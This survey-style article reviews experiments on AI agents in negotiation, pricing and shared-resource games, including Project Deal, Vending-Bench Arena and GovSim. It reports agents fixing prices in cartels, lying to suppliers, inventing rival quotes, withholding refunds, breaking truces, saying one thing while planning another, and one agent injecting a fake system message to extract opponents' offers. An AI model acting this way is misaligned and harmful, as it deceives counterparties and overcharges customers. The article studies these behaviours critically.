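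Vaccaro and colleagues had GPT-4.5 rate each set of instructions from 0 to 100 for warmth (friendliness and empathy) and dominance (firmness in pursuing one's own interests). Warmer agents earned more on average, mainly because they reached more deals. Dominant agents got better prices, but their conversations were longer and more often ended without a deal. In negotiations that ended in a deal, warm agents earned fewer points than cold ones. Warm agents may have lowered their average by closing some difficult deals that colder agents would have abandoned, so this result doesn't necessarily mean that warmth led to worse terms.

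MIT Sloan's *Even AI won’t tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) describes "The Art of the Deal", an agent instructed to use ruthless tactics with no regard for fairness. Other agents routinely walked away from it. Another agent, "Therapist 2.0", was instructed to build rapport above all, and then to use everything it learned to get as much as possible out of the deal. It did well for itself, and its opponents rated it highly. Its warmth showed in how it talked, even though its goal was selfish, so a tester who saw only its offers in an ultimatum game would have missed that warmth.

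Another agent, "Inject+Voss", sent its opponents a fake system message asking them to list their offers from opening to best and promising that it wouldn't see the answers. It claimed more value than any other agent, but its opponents' ratings placed it in the bottom 4%. The overall winner, "NegoMate", planned its goals and limits before each negotiation and reached a deal 81% of the time.

The study did not assign warmth at random, so the people who wrote warm instructions may have been better negotiators or may have written better instructions in other ways. The main analysis adjusted only for dominance. The opponents' ratings also came from models, although they correlated at 0.58 with ratings from people in a check.

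### A market in real belongings

Agents in Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) had to find their own partners and deals, which all of these earlier studies had assigned. In interviews of less than ten minutes each, Claude asked 69 Anthropic employees what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agents should negotiate. Each employee had a budget of $100. For a week, the agents posted offers in a Slack channel, haggled and closed deals in ordinary language, without asking the employees for approval. Afterwards, the employees handed over the actual goods.

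Anthropic ran four versions of the market at the same time. In two of them, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, its strongest model at the time. In the other two, each participant had a 50% chance of getting an agent that ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest. Participants learned about this difference, and which version would count, only after completing a survey. One of the all-Opus markets counted, and its agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total.

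The random assignment allows a fair comparison of the two models for the same people or the same items.

| Effect of having Opus instead of Haiku | Estimate | Significant at the 5% level |
|---|---|---|
| Deals per person | 2.07 more | yes |
| Chance that an item sells | 6.6 percentage points higher | no |
| Price received for the same item | $2.68 higher | yes |
| Price paid for the same item | $2.45 lower | yes |
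| Satisfaction with a deal, from 1 to 7 | 0.22 higher | no |

The mean price was $20.05, so the price effects amount to about 13% and 12% of a typical deal. Some gaps were much larger. Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38. Opus asked $60 for a lab-grown ruby and several bidders pushed the price up to $65, whereas Haiku asked $40 and let the buyer talk it down to $35.

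People did not seem to notice the difference. On a scale where 4 is fair to both sides, they rated Opus's deals 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 those with Haiku, a split that could easily be chance.

The market also revealed mistakes that a game with fixed payoffs can't, because in such a game the tester sets the agent's goal. One agent bought its owner a snowboard identical to one the owner already had. Another, while arranging for someone to spend a day with a colleague's dog, made up a story about having just moved into a new home. Unlike the invented alternatives in the house sale, this story brought no obvious advantage, and Anthropic suspects that Claude had slipped into playing a human.

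The market was more realistic, but Anthropic did not control who dealt with whom. If Opus was better at spotting promising buyers and sellers, part of its price advantage may come from its choice of partners rather than its bargaining. The participants were also volunteers trading with colleagues, and had little reason to cheat each other.

Telling an agent to bargain hard had no significant effect. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but they had also set higher asking prices in their interviews, and the difference shrank to about $1 after Anthropic adjusted for that. Aggressive buyers paid an estimated $0.56 more. This seems to conflict with the competition, where only the instructions could make a difference, but competitors had tested and refined theirs, while most Project Deal participants made just a remark or two in an interview. The estimates are also imprecise. The published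 figures for aggressive buyers imply a 95% interval from about $3.30 less to $4.50 more, so a saving as large as the one from having Opus is still possible.

### Whether ultimatum behaviour would have forecast the market

An ultimatum test probably wouldn't have forecast the market's main results. It measures how a player reacts to an unfair split that it can see, and in the market nobody could see the split. If the owner of the folding bike would have taken $30 and the buyer would have paid $70, a price of $38 gives the buyer $32 of the $40 gain and the seller only $8. But the seller's agent doesn't know about the $70, so even a strong dislike of unfair splits gives it no reason to refuse. People may have rated Haiku's deals as fair because they couldn't see the split either. The number of deals also depended partly on finding partners, which an ultimatum player never has to do.

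A tester might still have guessed from the ultimatum game which model would get better prices. If stronger models make lower offers, as Kitadai and colleagues' result suggests, Opus would offer less than Haiku in the game, and the tester could expect it to bargain harder in the market. But a general ability benchmark would rank the two models the same way, so the game would add nothing to the forecast.

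The ultimatum game is better at predicting why the agent "The Art of the Deal" failed, since people and some models refuse offers that are too greedy, even when refusing leaves them worse off. But testing only the underlying model would have given that agent and "Therapist 2.0" the same score. To tell them apart, a tester would have had to run the game with each agent's full instructions.

No study appears to have measured the same models in an ultimatum game and in a real market. *Evaluating Negotiation Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2025) combines a one-shot ultimatum game with an open-ended bargaining task, but that task is not a market. Ríos and colleagues came closer, because their six models also played an ultimatum game with several rounds of talk. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best there as well, keeping an average of 83 units as the proposer against GPT-4.1 mini. This suggests that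 bargaining skill carries over from one two-player conversation to another, but it doesn't show that a model's sense of fairness does.

To test that, researchers would need to have many models play both the ultimatum game and alternating offers, then randomly assign the models to people in a market like Anthropic's. A cheaper option would be to assign them to simulated businesses that haggle with suppliers.

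## Price competition in a simple game and in a year-long simulation

Sellers who agree to keep prices high cooperate with each other at their customers' expense, which economists call collusion. A seller that secretly breaks the agreement is a defector in the game, but its customers pay less. A high cooperation rate may therefore be a bad sign when the players are supposed to compete. Researchers have looked for collusion by AI models in a small pricing game and in a simulated year of business.

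### Why sellers undercut each other

In the simple game, named after the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand, all sellers pay the same cost per item and set their prices at the same time. The seller with the lowest price gets all the customers, and sellers who tie for the lowest price share them equally.

Suppose three sellers pay $1.50 for a drink and all charge $2.15. Each makes 65 cents a drink but serves only a third of the customers, so it earns about 22 cents per customer in the market. A seller that drops to $2.14 serves everyone and earns 64 cents per customer. The other two can work this out too, so in a single round a shared price is stable only if it is within a cent or two of cost.

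If the game repeats, undercutting can cost a seller its future profits. Let π be the total profit per round at the agreed price, *N* the number of sellers, and δ the discount factor, which can stand for the chance of another round. A seller that keeps to the agreement expects

π/*N* × (1 + δ + δ² + …) = π/(*N*(1 − δ)).

A seller that undercuts very slightly takes almost all of π once. If the others respond by selling at cost forever, it earns nothing after that. Keeping to the agreement is at least as profitable when

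π/(*N*(1 − δ)) ≥ π, which simplifies to δ ≥ 1 − 1/*N*.

The threshold is 0.5 for two sellers, 0.67 for three and 0.875 for eight. It rises because each seller's share of the profit shrinks with more sellers, while the reward for undercutting stays the same. The formula assumes that the others notice a price cut at once and never cooperate again, and that nobody knows which round will be the last.

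### Pricing agents with and without a way to talk

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, first released in January 2024, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer had two language-model agents set prices against each other for 300 rounds. The researchers prompted each agent to maximise its firm's long-term profit but did not mention collusion, retaliation or price wars. The agents could not exchange messages. After each round they saw all the prices and their own sales and profit, but the researchers did not tell them how demand worked or that the rival was a computer program.

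The products in this version differ slightly, so a cheaper seller gains customers without taking them all. With two otherwise equal firms, the ratio of their sales is

*q*₁/*q*₂ = e^((*p*₂ − *p*₁)/μ),

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the prices, in suitable units, and μ measures how different the products are. If μ is 0.25, a firm that charges 0.1 less than its rival sells about 1.5 times as much. Competition therefore leaves some profit even in a single round, and a price above cost is not enough to show collusion. Fish and colleagues compared the agents' prices with the equilibrium of the single round and found that they quickly and consistently settled well above it.

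The instructions affected how far above the competitive level the agents' prices settled. One prompt repeated that the agent should focus on long-term profit, and another mentioned that lowering the price could increase sales. Prices were above that level with both prompts, but with the first, the firms' combined profits came close to what a monopolist would earn. A score for how much the agents collude would therefore have changed with the wording.

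The agents' written reasoning often mentioned avoiding price wars, so Fish and colleagues tested whether this concern affected their prices. They reset a simulation to an earlier point, replaced an agent's reasoning with a passage from another run about avoiding price wars, and let the simulation continue. The agent then set substantially higher prices. The agents also tended to respond to a rival's low price by keeping their own prices low for several rounds, though this response weakened over time. It is milder than the permanent punishment in the formula, but it still makes undercutting less profitable. A later version of the paper repeated the main experiment with GPT-5.2 and got similar results.

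Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) described a Bertrand game with three to eight agents. Each agent paid the same wholesale price and aimed to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, one said in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on price floors. When Anthropic removed all direct communication, the agents used a public board of listings to match each other's prices to the penny.

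Anthropic calls both outcomes collusion, but the evidence for the second is weaker because identical sellers should also end up with identical prices under fierce competition. If the wholesale price were 10, matching prices of 10.01 would indicate competition, but matching prices of 15 would not. Anthropic does not report the prices, the models, or the number of runs. The report also doesn't break down the results by number of sellers, so we can't tell whether eight agents found it harder to collude than three, as the formula predicts.

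Fish and colleagues' results make silent collusion plausible, since their agents had no communication channel either. But they studied pairs of agents, for which the threshold for collusion is lowest.

### A year with rival machines

Vending-Bench 2, by Andon Labs, tests whether an agent can run a vending machine business for a simulated year. *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence* reports that the agent starts with $500 and pays a fee of $2 a day. The agent finds suppliers through internet searches, negotiates with them by email, stocks the machine and sets prices, while demand changes with the season, the day and the weather. A run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages and is scored only on the final bank balance. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* adds that some suppliers are adversarial and that a model's main score is its average over five runs.

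In the competitive version, Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run machines at the same location. They can email each other, trade goods, send money and report rivals for unfair behaviour. Customers almost always choose the cheapest option, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), so the Arena contains something close to a Bertrand game.

The worked example of $1.50 drinks comes from a round in July 2026. In a TechCrunch account that Reece (2026) quotes, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that all the agents charge at least $2.15 and promised they would sell out within days at a profit. When the others agreed, Sol dropped its own price to $2.14.

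In a Bertrand game, undercutting would have won Sol all the customers. In the simulation, a machine can sell only what it has in stock. If all the machines would have sold out at $2.15, undercutting gained Sol only a faster sale and an earlier chance to restock. The two prices alone are not enough to calculate the value of breaking that agreement.

Impatience also doesn't explain an early betrayal well. Only the final balance counts, so a dollar earned in November is worth as much as one earned in March, except that the earlier dollar could be used to buy stock. By the formula, three sellers should be able to sustain an agreement easily for most of the year. Knowing when the year ends makes an agreement harder to sustain, and at least Opus 4.8 was planning for the end, since it kept notes under the name "ENDGAME_PLAN".

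### From Opus 4.6 to Opus 5

The table lists Anthropic's models roughly in order of release. It combines behaviour from the Arena and from the single-player test.

| Model | Price agreements | Dealings with suppliers and customers |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Recruited all three rivals into a cartel | Lied to suppliers and about a refund |
| Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview | Formed cartels | Engaged in deception |
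| Opus 4.8 | Fixed prices, but less often | No deception found |
| Fable 5 | Proposed collusion in the Arena | Lied to a supplier about a rival quote |
| Opus 5 | Proposed and joined agreements, broke 11 truces | Invented rival quotes, paid almost no refunds |

*Claude Opus 4.6 Reasons More Over Harder Problems* reports that Opus 4.6 earned $8,017.59 on average in the single-player test in February 2026. The previous record was $5,478.16. Part of its profit came from lies. According to Claude World, it told one supplier that it bought more than 500 units a month "exclusively from you" when it had been ordering from competitors, and got a 40% discount. In its review of the year, it listed avoiding refunds among its successful strategies.

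Opus 4.8, released in May, was more honest than Opus 4.7 but worse at business. Andon Labs found that it sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers and accepted supplier prices about twice as high. It still colluded on prices. In one run, it considered whether a rival might report it, decided that the simulation allowed price coordination, and raised its main drink prices by about 34%. It also threatened a price war against an agent that had stopped charging the agreed prices, much like the punishment in the repeated Bertrand game. When it turned down a chance to collude, it usually seemed to do so because of possible penalties rather than ethics.

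Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) appeared twelve days later. Across five Arena runs, Claude Fable 5 was the only agent that started any collusion. Opus 4.8 accepted its invitations, but OpenAI's GPT-5.5 never did. Fable 5 still finished behind both. It also planned to turn one competitor into a dependent wholesale customer whose prices it could dictate.

GPT-5.5's behaviour would have been a poor predictor of that of its successor, Sol, which both proposed a price floor and broke it. TechFeed reports that Sol finished first in the July round with about $7,400, ahead of Claude Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, with about $3,200. Opus 5 averaged $11,182 in the single-player test, although Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) gives that figure as a result of the competition.

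TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 broke truces 11 times across all runs, compared with twice for GPT and once for Kimi, although Sol's one-cent betrayal was the most widely repeated story from that round. These counts don't adjust for the number of agreements each model entered, and a model that enters more has more opportunities to break them. One bad relationship in a single run could also account for several breaches. Some of the broken truces probably lowered prices for customers.

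The refunds are easier to interpret. Opus 5 refunded customers a total of $8.54 across six Arena runs, or about $1.42 per simulated year. This is hard to see as a serious refund policy, even without knowing how many complaints were justified.

The Arena's results are hard to compare across months because the opponents changed. Fable 5 met one rival that accepted collusion and one that refused it, while Opus 5 met two other models. Affonso's comparison of models in matrix games had the same problem, with scripted opponents as a partial remedy. An Arena run with fixed opponents would also help, although an agent that negotiates by email is much harder to script than one that cooperates or defects.

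### Nine cartels against four

Five runs are too few to estimate how often a model colludes, so Andon Labs ran 24 more in other business simulations that it uses internally. Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12.

Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a difference this large by chance. Suppose the model makes no difference, and 13 of the 24 runs will end in a cartel regardless. The probability that exactly 9 of those 13 are Fable 5's is

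C(12, 9) × C(12, 4)/C(24, 13) = 220 × 495/2,496,144 ≈ 0.044,

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs from *n*. Adding the more extreme splits of 10, 11 and 12 brings this to about 0.050. An equally large difference in favour of Opus 4.8 is just as likely, so the two-sided p-value is about 0.0995, which misses the usual 5% level.

The result is still some evidence that Fable 5 colludes more, especially since it also started all the collusion in the Arena, but 75% and 33% are not reliable estimates. If those were the true rates, Andon Labs would need about 26 runs of each model for an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. That many runs of a small pricing game would cost very little, whereas one run of Vending-Bench 2 produces 60 to 100 million tokens.

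Fable 5 also sent other agents about six times as many emails as Opus 4.8, which gave it more chances to form a cartel even if it was no more prone to collusion. Andon Labs found that email volume does not fully explain the difference, because the share of emails about coordination was also more than twice as high for Fable 5.

Researchers also need a definition of a cartel that a grader can apply to messages. NeuronFeed's *Claude Fable 5 shows increased deception and price fixing* describes a run in which Fable 5 refused in writing to join a cartel while privately planning to match its competitors' prices. A count based on emails would record a refusal, but customers might pay the same as under a cartel. Prices were the only evidence in Anthropic's game without a private channel, and a researcher studying the Arena could analyse its prices in the same way.

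### Did training cause the ruthless conduct?

In its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8, Anthropic offers an explanation for the change from Opus 4.7. It had trained Opus 4.7 in business skills and in resisting adversarial agents, and later found that this training contributed to dishonesty and other misbehaviour. After Anthropic removed the training for Opus 4.8, the lies disappeared, but the model became easier to scam and worse at negotiating.

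This explanation is plausible and comes from the people who know what the training contained. It also fits both changes, since a model that has practised against dishonest suppliers might learn both to spot lies and to tell them. But Anthropic does not report training the same model with and without this material, and Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 may have differed in other ways.

The explanation accounts for lying better than for collusion. Opus 4.8 still fixed prices after Anthropic removed the training, though less often. Fish and colleagues found prices above the competitive level in much older models, and there is no sign that anyone had trained those models to be ruthless in business. A model told to maximise profit may need only a basic understanding of price wars to see the advantage of avoiding one.

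Later models make it harder to assess the theory that training in business tends to produce dishonesty. Fable 5 and Opus 5 both lied to suppliers again. When Anthropic released Opus 4.8, it said it was working on new training to improve business skills while keeping the model ethical. If Fable 5 and Opus 5 received that training, their lies would support the theory, but otherwise the lies must have another source. Fable 5 fits the theory less well than Opus 5 does. Dishonesty was supposed to come with commercial success, but Fable 5 scored well below Opus 4.7 in the single-player test.

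Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 describes it as the company's most aligned model to date on its automated behavioural audit, in which one model simulates users and tools to probe another for bad behaviour. The card's contents list no vending test. The audit covers many kinds of misconduct, most of them unrelated to selling drinks, so its result doesn't contradict the vending result. But anyone who took the audit score as a measure of general honesty would have expected fewer invented quotes. The problem of convergent validity therefore also arises between two fairly rich tests.

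### What the pricing game missed

In both the pricing game and the Arena, agents told to make money soon try to keep prices up, and they do so explicitly when they can talk to each other. Someone who had seen only Anthropic's pricing game could have predicted that cartels would form in the Arena.

We can't tell whether the pricing game would have predicted which models would form them, because Anthropic doesn't name the models in it. Nobody can check whether the game would have picked out GPT-5.5, which refused every invitation, or ranked Fable 5 above Opus 4.8. That comparison would be easy to run, and it would be a better test of predictive validity than the general resemblance between the two sets of results.

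Opus 4.8 and Opus 4.6 both fixed prices in the Arena, but Opus 4.8 otherwise dealt honestly, while Opus 4.6 also lied. The pricing game can't show this difference because it has no suppliers to deceive and no customers asking for refunds. A tester would have to think of those parties in advance and add them to the game.

Betrayal, by contrast, is possible in any repeated pricing game with messages, because an agent can agree to a price floor and then undercut it. Anthropic reports no such breach in its pricing game, though in the same report, agents in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with communication all ended up defecting at once. The pricing game may have differed from the July Arena because of who was playing. Anthropic warns that agents running on the same model tend to make the same choices, and if a copy matches its partner's choices, undercutting brings little profit. The July Arena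 mixed models from three developers, so an agent had less reason to expect its rivals to act as it did. Length may also matter, since a year leaves far more time for an agreement to break down than a few rounds do.

A tester could separate these explanations by putting Opus 5, Sol and Kimi K3 into a simple Bertrand game with a private channel, first for ten rounds and then for 300, and counting the agreements made and broken. If Opus 5 again broke a larger share than the others, the short game would have been an adequate test for betrayal. If it kept its agreements, its betrayals in the Arena probably came from something the simple game lacks, such as uncertain stock or a rival close to bankruptcy.

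### An instruction to make money in a simulated world

The prompts gave all of these agents the goal of making a profit, so it is hard to tell whether their behaviour reflects a selfish disposition or obedience. *CoopEval* has the same problem because its prompts also set a selfish goal. Anthropic advises caution with prompts that encourage ruthless profit-seeking, according to *Anthropic Releases Claude Opus 4.6 System Card* (2026).

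But the instruction did not require lying, and the same goal produced different conduct in different models. GPT-5.5 never joined a cartel in the five runs against Fable 5, and Opus 4.8 overpaid suppliers but did not invent a competing offer, so at least some of the variation comes from the models. Companies will also give agents goals like this one, which makes the results relevant to deployment even if they are weak evidence of what a model would do without such a goal. The obvious missing experiment is to add a sentence telling the agent to obey competition law and treat customers fairly. If the collusion and the withheld refunds stopped, the problem would mostly be incomplete instructions.

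The agents also knew they were in a simulation, at least some of the time. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment because "customers are part of the simulation anyway". A person who bankrupts a friend in a board game isn't necessarily ruthless at work, and the same may be true of a model. In Retail Systems' *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation*, Andon Labs' co-founder calls this comparison weak because models may not reliably tell a simulation from reality. In 2026, models broke into real systems during tests, which partly supports this worry, though those models had been told their surroundings were simulated.

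Fable 5 also kept some limits despite knowing it was in a simulation. It refused when Andon Labs tried to get it to commit insurance fraud, although both the fraud and the cartels were simulated. It had also called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation" but pursued it later in the same run. Andon Labs speculates that the model avoids what is easy to detect rather than what is most harmful. Fraud may also be a more familiar example of wrongdoing from its training, and one refusal isn't enough evidence to choose between these explanations.

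Testing agents with real money would remove some of this doubt. In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's office for about a month. Its prompt included an instruction to make a profit and a warning that it could go bankrupt. A single shop has nobody to collude with, so a test of price-fixing would need several competing agents. The experimenters would also have to repay any customers the agents overcharged.

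## Shared resources, long horizons and large groups

A commons simulation can carry the resource over between rounds, add detail to the world or include more agents. These changes make the test look more like real work, but they improve forecasts only if they reveal differences between models that a small game would miss.

An earlier benchmark, Melting Pot, focused on how agents trained by trial and error behave with unfamiliar partners. It keeps the rules of a world separate from the population in it, so a tester can place a trained agent among strangers. This matters because an agent that has met only its training partners may have learned their habits and little about cooperation in general. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) later applied the same idea to language models.

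### Five agents and a lake

In GovSim, which Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) presented in *Cooperate or Collapse*, five copies of a language model fish in a shared lake for up to 12 months. The lake holds at most 100 tons of fish. Each month has the same steps:

1. Each agent privately decides how much to catch. The program carries out all the catches at once and makes them public.
2. The agents discuss whatever they like in ordinary language.
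3. The remaining fish double, up to the limit of 100 tons.
4. If fewer than 5 tons are left, the stock collapses and nobody can fish again.

The agents can take 50 tons a month from a full lake indefinitely, or 10 tons each. If each takes 12, 40 tons remain and grow back to 80. After a second month like that, 20 tons remain and grow to 40. In the third month the agents want 60 tons and empty the lake. A slightly greedy group therefore sees the stock fall twice and has two chances to talk before the lake is empty, which can't happen in a one-shot game.

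Piatti and colleagues ran each model 15 times, five times with the lake and five times each with a pasture and a river that follow the same arithmetic. These were the results in 2024:

| Model | Runs that lasted 12 months | Average months survived |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8 of 15 | 9.3 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 7 of 15 | 6.9 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 6 of 15 | 6.6 |
| Qwen-110B | 3 of 15 | 4.5 |
| GPT-4 | 1 of 15 | 3.9 |
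| Eight others | 0 of 15 | 1.0 to 1.8 |

Most of the eight lowest-ranked models used up nearly the whole resource in the first month. Piatti and colleagues found signs that the models didn't understand the consequences, so greed may not be the explanation. They gave each model short problems about the same resource, with no group to play with. The share of problems in which a model chose a sustainable catch accounted for 92% of the variation in survival time. Even the best model chose one only about 30% of the time. The 92% partly reflects the large gap between models that failed at once and the few that didn't, but it suggests that a short test of competence could have predicted much of the result.

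Adding one sentence to the agents' memory lengthened survival by four months on average. The sentence said that the resource would shrink if everyone took more than a certain amount. Piatti and colleagues describe this as moral reasoning of the "what if everybody did that?" kind. But the sentence also gave the agents the sustainable limit, which many had been unable to work out, so the improvement may have little to do with morality.

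Conversation also helped. Among the four models with the best survival rates, agents overused the resource by 22% more when they couldn't talk. A test without messages would therefore have underestimated how well these models manage a shared resource when they can agree on limits.

### Sanctions, moral stakes and unequal power

Later studies each changed one part of GovSim, though most changed other things too. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues replaced the lake with their public goods game with sanctions and removed the conversation. Their most generous model, Llama 3.3, contributed about as much as people had in a similar experiment, but its behaviour again differed despite the similar average. People punished about five times for every three rewards, while the Llama agents punished about once for every 17 rewards.

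*When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (Backmann, Guzman Piedrahita et al., 2025) used GovSim's framework for two-player games with moral stakes. In one, a company could gain customers by training its AI on data that violated users' privacy. All nine models cooperated more in the moral versions than in a neutral one. GPT-4o's cooperation rate rose from 20% to 68%, and Qwen3-235B's from 0% to 8%.

In Backmann and colleagues' study, cooperation rates in the neutral game would have been far too low as forecasts of those in the moral versions, but the models ranked similarly in both, with a rank correlation of about 0.91. This is closer agreement than one would expect from Cobben and colleagues' stories, in which models that had all defected in bare games differed widely. However, Backmann and colleagues' moral versions kept the numerical payoffs and scripted opponents, so the two tests shared most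 of their format.

Unequal power had a much larger effect on the ranking. In Borah (2026), *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, four copies of a model share a pool that starts at $120 and doubles after each round, but never exceeds $120. In two of the unequal versions, one agent moves last, after seeing what the others took. A "boss" can take at most $30, and a "king" can take everything left. In a third version, the king also tells the others how much is in the pool and may lie. The table shows how often the pool lasted 12 rounds, with five runs for each entry.

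| Model | Equals | Boss | King | King who may lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 100% | 100% | 60% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| o3 | 100% | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 40% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Five of these models had perfect scores as equals, so that version couldn't have predicted which would fail under a boss or a king.

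Collapsing the pool is a poor strategy even for a selfish king. An agent's payoff each round is a third of what it takes plus a quarter of what everyone leaves. Suppose the other three take $15 each from a full pool, which leaves $75. A king who takes it all earns 75/3 = 25 once and nothing afterwards. A king who takes $15 earns 15/3 + 60/4 = 20, and the remaining $60 doubles to refill the pool for the next round. GPT-4o-mini's kings took 96% of what was left on average and their games lasted one round, so they were certainly short-sighted and may also have been greedy.

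GPT-4o survived in 53% of runs in GovSim and in all of Borah's runs with equals. Both simulate a shared, regrowing resource and the model is the same, so the difference must come from the set-up. One likely reason is that Borah's agents earn points for what they leave. Taking another $3 earns an agent 1 point but lowers its share of the remainder by 0.75 points, so its immediate net gain is only 0.25 points. In GovSim, agents get nothing for a fish left in the lake until a later month.

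### Agents that write their own laws

*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) tested eight newer models on a version of the lake. Each agent needs seven fish a round and drops out permanently if it can't cover a shortfall from savings. When fish were plentiful, 72.5% of the 40 runs lasted all 12 rounds with at least one agent left, but only 52.5% ended without any agent starving. Because this version adds the need for food, its results can't be used to measure how much models have improved since 2024.

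In another version, the agents could propose laws as short programs, preview each law's effects and vote on it. The share of runs in which nobody starved rose to 75%, though the increase was no longer statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests. When the lake could not feed all five agents, laws barely helped. The agents often proposed laws to remove a member but almost always voted them down.

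Qwen 3.5 122B voted for its own removal laws 85% of the time when the preview named another agent, but only 3% of the time when it named Qwen's own agent. A fixed set of actions would have hidden this difference. But the votes also depended heavily on presentation. Rehm took a law from one run and varied what voters saw. The law passed 8% of the time when the preview named an agent who would be removed immediately, and 55% when the removal would happen later and the preview showed no victim. In a separate test, changing one sentence of framing raised approval of an agent's own removal from 2.5% to 91%. The wording effects found in matrix games evidently occur in more detailed simulated societies too.

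### New scenarios and unfamiliar partners

The Concordia contest of 2024 tested whether agents could cooperate in stories they hadn't seen. All 25 teams had to use Gemma 2, a small Google model, and competed by writing the code around it, such as memory and planning steps. The stories came from five templates: friends choosing a pub, merchants haggling, workers deciding whether to strike, villages forming an alliance, and a reality show built from classic games. A "game master" program turned the agents' attempted actions into events in the story and computed the scores.

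Smith and colleagues tested agents in two modes. In resident mode, copies of the entered agent form the majority and a few strangers join them, which shows whether the group keeps cooperating. In visitor mode, the entered agent is in the minority and has to work out the others' customs. Teams developed their agents mostly on public scenarios, and the final test used 14 scenarios they had not seen.

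On a scale from 0, the theoretical minimum in each scenario, to 1, the maximum, the average score was 0.426. Only five agents did significantly better than a simple baseline designed to choose rationally. Expected scores were 10 to 20 percentage points lower in scenarios that required persuasion, negotiation or discouraging antisocial behaviour. Without scores from people, it is hard to say how bad 0.426 is.

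Several teams reported much higher scores on the public scenarios than in the final test, probably because they had tuned their agents to those scenarios. The unseen scenarios changed the time, the place, the number of players and the partners but used the same five templates, so the agents had trouble even with modest changes. Moving from a matrix game to a real shared budget is a much larger change. But the contest is weak evidence about current models, because it used one small model from 2024, which sometimes failed to produce relevant output.

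Xie, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *M3-BENCH*, provide data for a more direct comparison of simple and complex games. They had 11 models play 24 games at four levels, from one-shot games for two players to games with hidden roles, alliances and deception. The models' average behaviour scores at the lowest and highest levels have a correlation of about 0.88 (95% interval about 0.59 to 0.97), so scores in the simplest games clearly predicted scores in the most complex ones, at least to some extent.

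As with Shoresh and colleagues' ratings, that something may be ability rather than cooperativeness, since the behaviour scores combine measures such as payoffs, cooperation and reaching one's goal, depending on the game. The tester also sets the rules in all 24 games. The result is more useful for predicting which model will play a complicated game well than for predicting which will exploit its colleagues.

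### A Martian settlement with human data

In the game Port of Mars, five settlers maintain a shared habitat while each pursues private goals. People have played it too, so Slumbers and colleagues could compare them with models. In each of nine rounds, players deal with unexpected events, hold a meeting, divide their time between repairs and their own projects, and trade. They can also play "dirty cards", which earn points but damage the habitat. Slumbers and colleagues chose the game partly because it is little known, so a model is less likely to have learned a strategy for it from its training text.

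Copies of Gemini 1.5 Flash received short descriptions of four outlooks that the human study had identified by questionnaire. The table compares how often players used a dirty card when they had one.

| Outlook | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical individualist | 15% | 14.3% |
| Egalitarian individualist | 13% | 14% |
| Hierarchical communitarian | 7% | 11.5% |
| Egalitarian communitarian | 4% | 8% |

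The order is the same, which would happen by chance one time in 24. But the four human groups spent about equally on repairs, while the communitarian models spent roughly twice as much as the individualist ones. The models seem to have exaggerated the traits in their descriptions. In further experiments with mixed personalities, 81% of the models' groups kept the habitat alive, well above the rate in recent human groups. Someone who checked only the dirty cards would have concluded that the simulation was a good stand-in for people.

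In the same game, an agent that had been told to be competitive and made leader said in a meeting that "the Port's health comes first" while privately planning to contribute as little as possible. A game with only a payoff table and no meeting gives agents no chance to say one thing and plan another. This example doesn't show whether a model would do so without being assigned a competitive personality.

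### From four players to hundreds

These groups had at most about seven members, but thousands of assistants may soon use the same online service without exchanging a message. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied this case by keeping the games simple and increasing the number of players. They instructed three models to be either selfish or public-spirited, and had each model describe strategies in words and then turn them into code. Running code takes very little compute, so they could collect 9,216 strategies and play them in groups of up to 256.

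They then simulated 512 users, each with an assistant. After every few games, a user compares results with a randomly chosen other user and may copy that user's model and attitude. The chance of copying is

1/(1 + e^(−(*b* − *a*))),

where *a* is the user's own payoff and *b* the other's, both on a scale from 0 to 1. It is 50% when the payoffs are equal and 73% when the gap is as large as possible, so success gives a fairly gentle push. The table shows where the population stood after about 2,000 generations. Welfare is 0% at the worst possible total payoff and 100% at the best.

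| Game | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 | Public-spirited users, groups of 4 | Public-spirited users, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 65% | 4% | 40% | 11% |
| Collective risk | 57% | 23% | 18% | 9% |
| Common pool | 91% | 15% | 56% | 19% |

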